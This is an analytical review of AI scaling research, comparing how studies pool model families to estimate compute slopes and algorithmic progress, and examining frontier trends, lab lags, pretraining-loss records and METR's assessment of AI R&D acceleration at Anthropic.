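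Epoch AI still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods give rates in this range and AI companies report similar ones. This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, since the methods draw on many of the same models and most assume that efficiency gains do not depend on scale. Epoch AI doubts that new model designs alone could explain the high rates. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI considers better data and scale-dependent innovations the main explanations, but is not sure that they account for all the measured progress. Recent gains made without much growth in training compute are evidence for better data rather than scale-dependent innovations.

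Its best guess, which also covers training after the initial stage, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 8 at the low end of that interval and 125,000 at the high end.

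## Benchmark scores across model families and developers

Most developers release only three to five sizes in a model family, too few to measure precisely how much that family gains from compute. Public leaderboards list scores for thousands of models, so several research groups have tried to pool scores across families without assuming that every family gets the same scores from the same compute.

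### One law for families of unequal efficiency

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), built a single law from about 100 public models. Their main analysis uses 77 base models, which have not yet had any fine-tuning to follow instructions, from 21 families. It has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills.
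2. Reduce the eight scores to three capability numbers with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first number, a kind of overall average, accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and all three together for about 97 percent.
3. Within each family f, fit K = θ_f·log C + ν_f, where K is a capability number and C is training compute. Each family has its own slope θ_f and its own constant ν_f.
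4. Across all families, fit one S-shaped curve from the capability numbers to the score on a harder task, score = σ(β·K + α). Here β and α are the same for every family.

Only the last step pools the families. An inefficient family needs more compute to reach the same capabilities, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the harder task, whoever made them and however much compute they took.

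To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and predicted the scores of larger ones. On questions in Persian, the typical error was 6 percentage points, compared with 14 for a curve fitted directly to compute. On two-digit multiplication, where they fitted the curves only to even smaller models, the errors were 10 and 35 points. They published their formulas in May 2024 and found that the predictions held for 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1.

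These forecasts require the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. They don't require its compute, so they can include models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require many steps, with a typical error of 1.5 points. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, a forecaster must also estimate its capabilities from compute, which requires the slope and constant for that model's family.

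### Developer effects in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, work with compute directly. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 that had scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After correcting each score y for guessing, they converted it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fitted

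log-odds = constant + 0.789·log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten major developers each have their own effect, and every other developer has one of three shared effects, depending on the average size of its models. This answers Whitfill's objection to pooled estimates of algorithmic progress, because it allows the major labs to differ in efficiency in the same year.

With a slope of 0.789, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 30 percent to 49 percent. Mertens and colleagues also use the slope to express the other effects as amounts of compute. An effect of δ on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.789). By this measure, methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last of their three periods. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as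 efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently.

Some of these factors are very uncertain. OpenAI's effect on the log-odds is 0.805, with a standard error of 0.692. That corresponds to a factor of about 10, with a one-standard-error range of 1.4 to 79.

Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. After removing the period and developer effects, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. If that spread is symmetric and the formula predicts a score of 50 percent, a tenth of models would score below about 35 percent and a tenth above about 65. Treating a developer as a single unit therefore groups together quite different models, which may include several families released in the same year and versions specialised for different tasks.

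Mertens and colleagues do not report a regression without developer effects, so it is hard to isolate how much those effects change the compute slope. Their appendix does fit a curve to the scores using compute alone. The curve rises by about 1.0 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, assuming its logarithm is natural, as in their matching curve for mathematics. Adding developer and period effects therefore seems to lower the slope from about 1.0 to 0.79. A drop is expected if later models and models from more efficient developers tend to use more compute. But this drop is only slightly larger than the slope's standard error of 0.19, and the two fits measure error differently.

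### Separate constants still pool the slopes

A developer effect raises or lowers that developer's line without changing its slope. If developers' slopes differ, and we ignore the period effects for simplicity, the common slope is the average

common slope = Σ(b_j·V_j) / ΣV_j

where b_j is developer j's own slope and V_j is the sum of the squared distances of its models' log compute from their average. Developers with many models, or with a wide range of sizes, therefore count the most. Suppose one developer gains 0.5 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute and has models two steps below, at and two steps above its average. Another gains 1.1 and has models one step below, at and one step above. Then V is 8 for the first and 2 for the second, and the common slope is 0.62. Using it for the second developer would miss nearly half of the gain from more compute.

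The slope of 0.789 still reflects some differences between developers, because the ten major developers made only 122 of the 809 models. The other 687 belong to the three broad groups, and each group's single constant doesn't adjust for differences between the developers in it.

According to Mertens and colleagues, there are too few models to estimate a slope for each developer. They do report slopes for parts of the data:

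| Models | Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.192 |
| Major developers, all 122 | 0.885 | 0.142 |
| Major developers, the half with less compute | 1.096 | 0.240 |
| Major developers, the half with more compute | 0.467 | 0.116 |

The slope for the larger models is less than half the slope for the smaller ones, which matters for one of the paper's main conclusions. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated training compute rose almost 5,000-fold. The common slope predicts a gain of 2.9 from the extra compute, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that scaling alone can account for the entire gain. The slope for larger models predicts 1.7, or about 70 percent of the actual gain. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but better methods would have a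 bigger role.

The slope may also have changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The differences are not statistically significant, but with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.19 the test could easily miss a change of that size.

### Tests of whether families share a slope

Ruan and colleagues' third step gives separate slopes for 12 families. For the first capability number, the slopes range from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's OPT to 0.58 for its CodeLlama. Some of this range could arise because benchmark scores rise slowly near the level of guessing, and most of the families with low slopes were trained with relatively little compute. But the fitted lines for OPT and CodeLlama are almost equally high at 10^23 operations, so their slopes must differ for some other reason. In three of Meta's other families, Ho, Denain and colleagues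 found slopes that differed by less than a factor of two.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested for a common slope directly. Their outcome is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it on software tasks. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends on the product of training compute C and an efficiency factor A. If the relation is a power law, then

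log Y = α + γ·log A + γ·log C

A more efficient family has a higher line, but every family has the same slope γ.

They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 family and within the Qwen 2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because training methods changed little within each. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after removing the constants.

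Part of the mismatch came from Llama 3.1, because Meta trained every size on the same text. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute needed to reach the same loss at the best split between parameters and data, which raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 percent. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

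A common slope can explain 94.9 percent of the variation even when the groups' own slopes differ considerably. If two groups cover equal ranges of compute and follow exactly straight lines, with slopes a fraction d above and below the average, a common slope explains 1/(1 + d²) of the variation. With d = 0.23, this is 94.9 percent, and the slopes are 0.56 and 0.35. Ten times the compute would then make one group's time horizon 3.6 times as long and the other's 2.2 times. The real data also contain noise, which leaves a smaller share of the variation for slope differences to explain, but 30 points from two families are not enough to separate the two effects well. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence decisive.

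Results are less uniform in a far larger dataset. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The analysis used random slopes, which let the gain from model size vary with the benchmark, the architecture, the account that submitted the model, the type of fine-tuning and combinations of these. The standard deviation of the slope was 94 percent of its mean. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, larger models would score worse than smaller ones in about one case in seven.

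Only 13 percent of the variance in slopes is between architectures, the closest match to families, which separate successive generations of models. Another 30 percent is between benchmarks and 17 percent is between submitting accounts. On their own, the differences between architectures would give a standard deviation of √0.13 × 94 percent, or 34 percent of the mean slope. The comparable figure in the example with two groups is 23 percent, so the two studies conflict less on this measure than in their headline numbers.

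Other differences between the studies would also make the slopes in *AI Cartography* more varied:

- The leaderboard includes many fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of the same base models, whereas Whitfill and colleagues chose two families with consistent training methods.
- Hardy and colleagues used raw scores, which can rise by many more points on one benchmark than on another even if the underlying ability improves equally.
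- They measured size by parameters. Two models with the same number of parameters can have seen very different amounts of text, and so have used very different amounts of compute.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability behind all six benchmarks and reported a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 for its slope against size. They calculated this reliability from how much the slope changed between random samples of test questions. It therefore indicates that the average slope does not depend on which questions the benchmarks contain. Because it does not measure how much families differ, it is not strong evidence that they share a common slope.

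*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) has a smaller but cleaner comparison, although it measures probe error rather than a benchmark score. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. With the same probe and task for five model families, each family's error closely followed a power law in model size, but the exponents differed. Doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3, with Gemma-4, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 in between. A tenfold increase in size would therefore remove 60 percent of the error for Qwen3.5 and 21 percent for Ministral-3.

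### A time-horizon forecast if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know whether the slope is constant because they use that assumption to forecast what happens if compute grows more slowly. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is

γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

They assume that algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows gains in algorithmic efficiency too. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

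The forecast uses the ratio between the two growth rates in OpenAI's record up to 2025, not the slope of 0.45. It applies that ratio to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. On the old trend, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2029, but in the forecast they reach it in 2033. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

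These delays are sensitive to small departures from a straight line. In the family data, the time horizon levelled off slightly for the models with the most compute, and a formula with a declining slope fitted a little better, explaining 97.2 percent of the variation. With that formula, the delay in reaching a time horizon of one week is seven years instead of two.

The model could also forecast long time horizons too late. It assumes that compute limits research, which rules out a period in which AI systems speed up their own development without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues consider a version in which progress also depends on the number of human researchers. In that version, halving only the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

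They use the slope of 0.45 in estimating algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They warn that slopes from two model families may not apply to other models.

### The best scores at each level of compute

Someone planning a training run may care more about what is achievable than about the average result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits an upper boundary to the scores of thousands of fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, the boundary is an S-shaped curve that gives the score 98 percent of models with the same pre-training compute do not exceed. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

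Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Across all six, the average error in this share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The boundary also held on most benchmarks for another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, including some from new families.

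Mathematics was the main exception, as the best scores on hard competition problems kept rising at the same compute, mostly among the larger models. In a related fit, the estimated attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on these problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The attainable MMLU-Pro score at a given amount of compute could still have been stable, because developers now train models of a given size on much more text, which takes more compute.

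Like the lowest-loss curve, the boundary can join points from different units. In the example of three labs where richer labs lead, the best score rises from 20 at 10^22 operations, achieved by the poorest lab, to 50 at 10^24, achieved by the richest. The boundary therefore rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute over this range, although every lab gains only 10. A lab that used the boundary to forecast its own progress would overestimate it.

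The boundary is more useful as a check on plans. A developer hoping to score well above it would need better methods than nearly everyone else has had at the same compute budget. Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary across periods only where the earlier and later models overlapped in compute, so those tests do not show how well it would extend to models larger than any in the data.

### Measuring the training choices

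Developer and family constants stand in for unmeasured differences. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure some of these differences by recording details of the architecture and training text of 92 base models, such as the share of the text that was computer code. Where developers had not described their data, the researchers had the model generate text freely and used the output as a clue to its training data. They then predicted benchmark scores with a method based on decision trees, first from parameters and tokens alone and then with the extra details.

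The details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percent. On MMLU, the average error fell from 4.0 to 3.5 points. A log-linear formula using the same parameter and token counts was off by 8.4 points, so the shape of the curve made a larger difference. Some of the trees' advantage may come from token counts that indicate a model's family, since models in one family often have identical counts. Liu and colleagues do not say that they kept each family together when splitting the models into training and test groups.

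The share of code in the training text was one of the most informative details. Models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code tended to do better at programming and worse on several language benchmarks. Other choices by the same developers could explain this association, so Liu and colleagues also trained small models on different mixtures of data. The results largely agreed with the pattern across published models.

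### Which models each fit can predict

A fit can describe past models well without being able to forecast a particular new one. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier methods by what a forecaster must already know. A formula that ignores model family, such as one David Owen proposed, applies to any developer but is less accurate. Ruan and colleagues' method uses information about the particular model, which is available only after someone has trained and tested it.

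Their own method predicts the benchmark scores of a larger model that a developer has not yet trained. It describes each family by a few skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. Each family has its own constant for each skill, but all families share the slopes for parameters, training tokens and the interaction between them, so one smaller model is enough to estimate a family's constants. Choshen and colleagues similarly used borrowed constants to predict loss.

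*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats the family constants as draws from a normal distribution. The spread of that distribution gives a range of plausible scores for a family with no earlier models.

| Study | A model from a new developer | The next, larger model of a known family |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Yes, after it has taken the standard benchmarks | Before training, only with the family's own slope |
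| Maia Polo and colleagues | No, the method needs one model from the family | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | A range of scores | Yes |
| Mertens and colleagues | Only a group average, not tested | A rough estimate, not tested |
| Whitfill and colleagues | No | Yes, if the common slope holds |
| Hardy and colleagues | No, the study measures variation | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit, within the tested range of compute | The same upper limit |
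| Liu and colleagues | Yes, if its size is ordinary and its training is documented | Only within the range of sizes in the data |

A wrong common slope causes larger errors the further a forecast extrapolates in compute. Suppose a family's true slope is a third lower than the 0.789 that Mertens and colleagues estimated. For a model with ten times the compute of the family's last one, the forecast would be too high by 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 points for a score near 50 percent. That is a smaller error than the 15 points, in either direction, by which a developer's models commonly miss the prediction. With a thousand times the compute, the slope error would make the forecast too high by 0.79 in log-odds, or about 19 points.

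## Field-wide trends over time and the records of single labs

Many forecasts plot progress against time, without considering compute or model family. The points are usually models that were the largest or most capable in the world when they were released, and the line through them is called a frontier trend. Each new point comes from whichever lab is ahead, so the trend can rise smoothly while each lab advances in steps.

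If three labs take turns training a very large model, one lab a year, and each model uses four times the compute of the one before, the compute used for the field's largest model grows 4-fold a year. Each lab, however, trains a new model only once every three years, so the compute of its largest model stays flat for three years and then jumps 64-fold. The 4-fold trend matches every lab's long-run average growth but not any lab's growth in any given year.

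### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew about 4.1-fold a year. Compute for the very largest models grew at almost the same rate. In its table of compute estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 operations in May 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, an increase of 4.2-fold a year.

OpenAI kept up that pace for only part of the period. Its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It then grew 1.6-fold a year to GPT-5, released in August 2025 and trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. Both estimates are rough, but even the top of the range for GPT-5 and the bottom of the range for GPT-4 give growth of only 3.8-fold a year. A forecaster who applied the 4-fold trend to OpenAI after GPT-4 would have predicted about nine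 times the compute that GPT-5 apparently used.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI also used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations.

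Transformer gives two reasons for the decrease in compute. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company needed them for experiments and serving users. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which would make GPT-5 a temporary exception to the rise in OpenAI's pretraining compute.

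Anthropic's models were also below the trend. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less, according to a company disclosure covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used 3.4 × 10^25. If compute had grown 4-fold a year from there, it would have passed 10^26 before the end of 2025.

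The field-wide trend continued despite these departures because another company, xAI, trained the largest model in 2025. The trend is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasts about the field, such as the size of the largest training run in two years or the electricity it will need, but a poor one for predicting what OpenAI or Anthropic will train next.

### Capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index

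The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This line rises 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. A second line, fitted to the 10 record-setters among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year.

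The same scores show how much each lab's best model improved. The table gives the gain in the best score over each half-year.

| Period | Frontier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| March to August 2025 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| March to August 2026 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

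After the first half-year, when reasoning models arrived, the frontier gained between 6 and 7.5 points in every period. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's gains in the same periods each varied fourfold. Google DeepMind had the best model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, but the lab's best score rose only 4 points in the next nine months while the frontier rose 9.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90 percent prediction interval around the reasoning trend. It applies to the next model that sets a record, and would be badly misleading as a forecast of a particular lab's next release. For 13 August 2026, the interval runs from 161.2 to 169.9, but the models Google DeepMind and DeepSeek released that day scored 157.1 and 155.2, both below that range.

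### One accelerating curve or two straight lines

A frontier made of straight lines can look like a curve. Suppose one kind of model scores 130 now and gains 6 points a year, while another scores 122 and gains 14. The second catches up after one year and then leads, so the best scores from now through year three are 130, 136, 150 and 164. A quadratic curve fits these four scores to within 1.2 points, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a score on the index. But the curve predicts 184 in year four and 208 in year five, while the second kind of model would score 178 and 192 if it kept gaining 14 points a year.

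A frontier can accelerate even if progress at each lab, or within each type of model, does not. If each stays on its own straight line, the frontier can only get steeper, because a line that takes the lead must be steeper than the one it passes.

The growth of a total can also accelerate while each company in it grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If a company growing 10-fold a year starts with a fifth of the combined revenue and the other company grows 3.5-fold a year, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third. The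 total's growth can approach 10-fold a year but cannot exceed it unless one of the companies speeds up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether two lines or a single curve better describes AI progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. They also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

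Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend 2 to 3 times as steep. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test gives good evidence against a single straight line but much weaker evidence against a smooth acceleration. One straight line did best on the fourth measure, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. That benchmark had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

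The estimated date of the break probably depends on whether the fit allows for a jump. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used two lines that had to meet, and found that scores began rising faster in April 2024, at 15.5 points a year instead of 8.3. Its 90 percent interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, a month before the first record-setting reasoning model. Lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, so the steeper line probably had to start early to reach the higher scores. In the newer fit, which allows for a jump, the two lines are 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024.

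Epoch AI checked its conclusions on four different selections of the data. Each combined several labs, so the checks show that the frontier changed pace but not whether each lab did. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the frontier by lab and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. Anthropic had no break then, but its progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025.

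Epoch AI's scores support the first part of this. OpenAI's best score rose only 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then jumped 7.6 points with o1-mini, its first reasoning model to set a new high, and rose 15.6 points a year up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score was already rising 11 points a year between July 2023 and June 2024, and rose 13 points a year from then until September 2025.

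The later break is less certain because it depends heavily on one model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's gains averaged 22 points a year. Stopping at Claude Opus 4.8, twelve days before Fable 5, lowers the average to 16.

### How long leaders stay ahead, and how far the others lag

The lead on the index passed from one company to another nine times from March 2023 to August 2026. OpenAI held it for almost a year after GPT-4 and later for three periods of six to seven months. Google DeepMind's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Reasoning models that have since been overtaken led for a median of 52 days, and the next model to take the lead often came from the same company.

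Some of these changes may be due to measurement error. Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro when it took the lead, and each score has a 90 percent interval of about 3 points either way. A frontier built from the highest scores also tends to include models that scored a little above their true level.

We can measure a lab's lag by taking its best model and finding how much earlier any lab first released a model that scored at least as high. The table lists the lags of eight labs, using each one's best model by the end of August 2026.

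| Lab | Best model | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
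| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | o1 | 16.3 |

Seven of the eight were between four and seven months behind the frontier. Because the frontier moves in steps, a small difference in score can change a lag considerably. If Qwen 3.8 Max had scored 0.3 points lower, its lag would have been 5.8 months instead of 4.9.

A lab's lag also changes over time, so shifting the frontier trend back by a fixed number of months does not describe its path either. DeepSeek was one month behind with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 7.5 months behind in December 2025 and 8.5 months behind in April 2026. Anthropic went from 5.5 months behind in September 2025 to first place in June 2026. These lags cover only released models, so a company with a better unreleased model is further ahead than its public scores suggest.

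### Compute slopes along one lab's history

Tracking a single lab removes the effect of changes in which lab leads the field, but the lab's methods still improve while its compute grows. The Rosetta Stone study by Ho, Denain and colleagues estimates that capability, on the study's scale, rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and that better methods add 0.297 a year.

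If a lab multiplies its compute by r each year, the logarithm of its compute rises by ln r. Dividing the yearly rise in capability by that amount gives the slope that an analyst would find along the lab's history:

apparent slope = 0.168 + 0.297/ln r

This is the η/γ formula for cities again, with better methods in place of rising pay.

| Yearly change in the lab's compute | Yearly rise in capability | Apparent compute slope |
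|---|---|---|
| Grows 4-fold | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Grows 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Halves | 0.18 | −0.26 |

The benefit of compute is 0.168 in all three rows, but the slowest-growing lab appears to get the most from compute, and the lab that cuts its compute seems to benefit from doing so.

OpenAI's record includes real cases of this kind. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability on the Rosetta Stone scale rose by 1.05, while the logarithm of compute rose by about 1.15. The apparent slope is 0.92, more than five times the slope within Meta's model families. If Meta's slope holds for OpenAI, extra compute accounts for 0.19 of the 1.05 gain, and the rest came from better methods and data. The compute estimates are uncertain enough that the apparent slope could be as low as 0.33, or even negative. If Epoch AI is right that compute fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the slope between those two models was negative,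 because OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 12 points.

The apparent slope gives poor forecasts when a lab's compute growth changes. Suppose a lab that has always increased its compute 4-fold a year slows to 1.5-fold. The slope of 0.38 predicts a yearly gain of 0.15, but the gain would be 0.37 if methods kept improving at the old rate. If slower compute growth also held back research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast of time horizons, the true gain might lie between the two.

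### OpenAI's loss record

Labs have much better data about themselves than outsiders can collect. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's base models on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 40 percent for GPT-4 to 47 percent for the later model.

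In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The long flat stretch before 2026 is the most useful part of this record because it separates the effect of pretraining from that of later stages. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. IT之家 reports that the three score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's capability sped up in 2024 while its pretraining loss hardly changed, so the frontier's 2024 break must have come mainly from later training and from letting models reason for longer. Outsiders had suspected this but could not show it from benchmark scores alone.

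Anthropic's record contains a similar case. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to IT之家, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lower loss also doesn't always mean a more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, well below o3's, but scored only 137. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits to development based partly on loss. Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining.

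The cause of the 2026 acceleration is harder to determine. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026) argues similarly in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it could not exploit before.

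On this reading, the 2026 drop is a large step by one lab after a long pause. It looks large next to a yearly decline of 0.022, but the fall from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 averages 0.05 to 0.06 a year. If gw is right, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, but if AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research, the fast decline should continue or steepen. A few months of data after the break are not enough to tell which is happening. Steady growth in compute is a poor explanation for the faster decline, because under the usual scaling law it makes the loss fall by less each year.

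Even within one lab, the measurements may not be comparable over time. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have had a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the acceleration smaller than 7.1-fold. The horizontal axis shows release dates, so a shorter wait between training and release would also look like faster progress.

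The lowest possible loss on this code is also unknown. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178, the exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The fall from 0.904 to 0.76 is then equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.5, and to a 970-fold increase if it is 0.7. Both values are compatible with the published losses.

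Comparing labs on loss requires common test data. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission and, according to thezvi, reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable. Companies with different tokenizers could report loss per byte of text instead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

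For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's records of training, compute and unreleased results, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

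METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had calculated earlier because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Including unreleased models also changed which explanations were plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could support a one-off step at Mythos, Anthropic's tier of especially capable models, with no other change in pace. The internal models continue the steeper path after that step.

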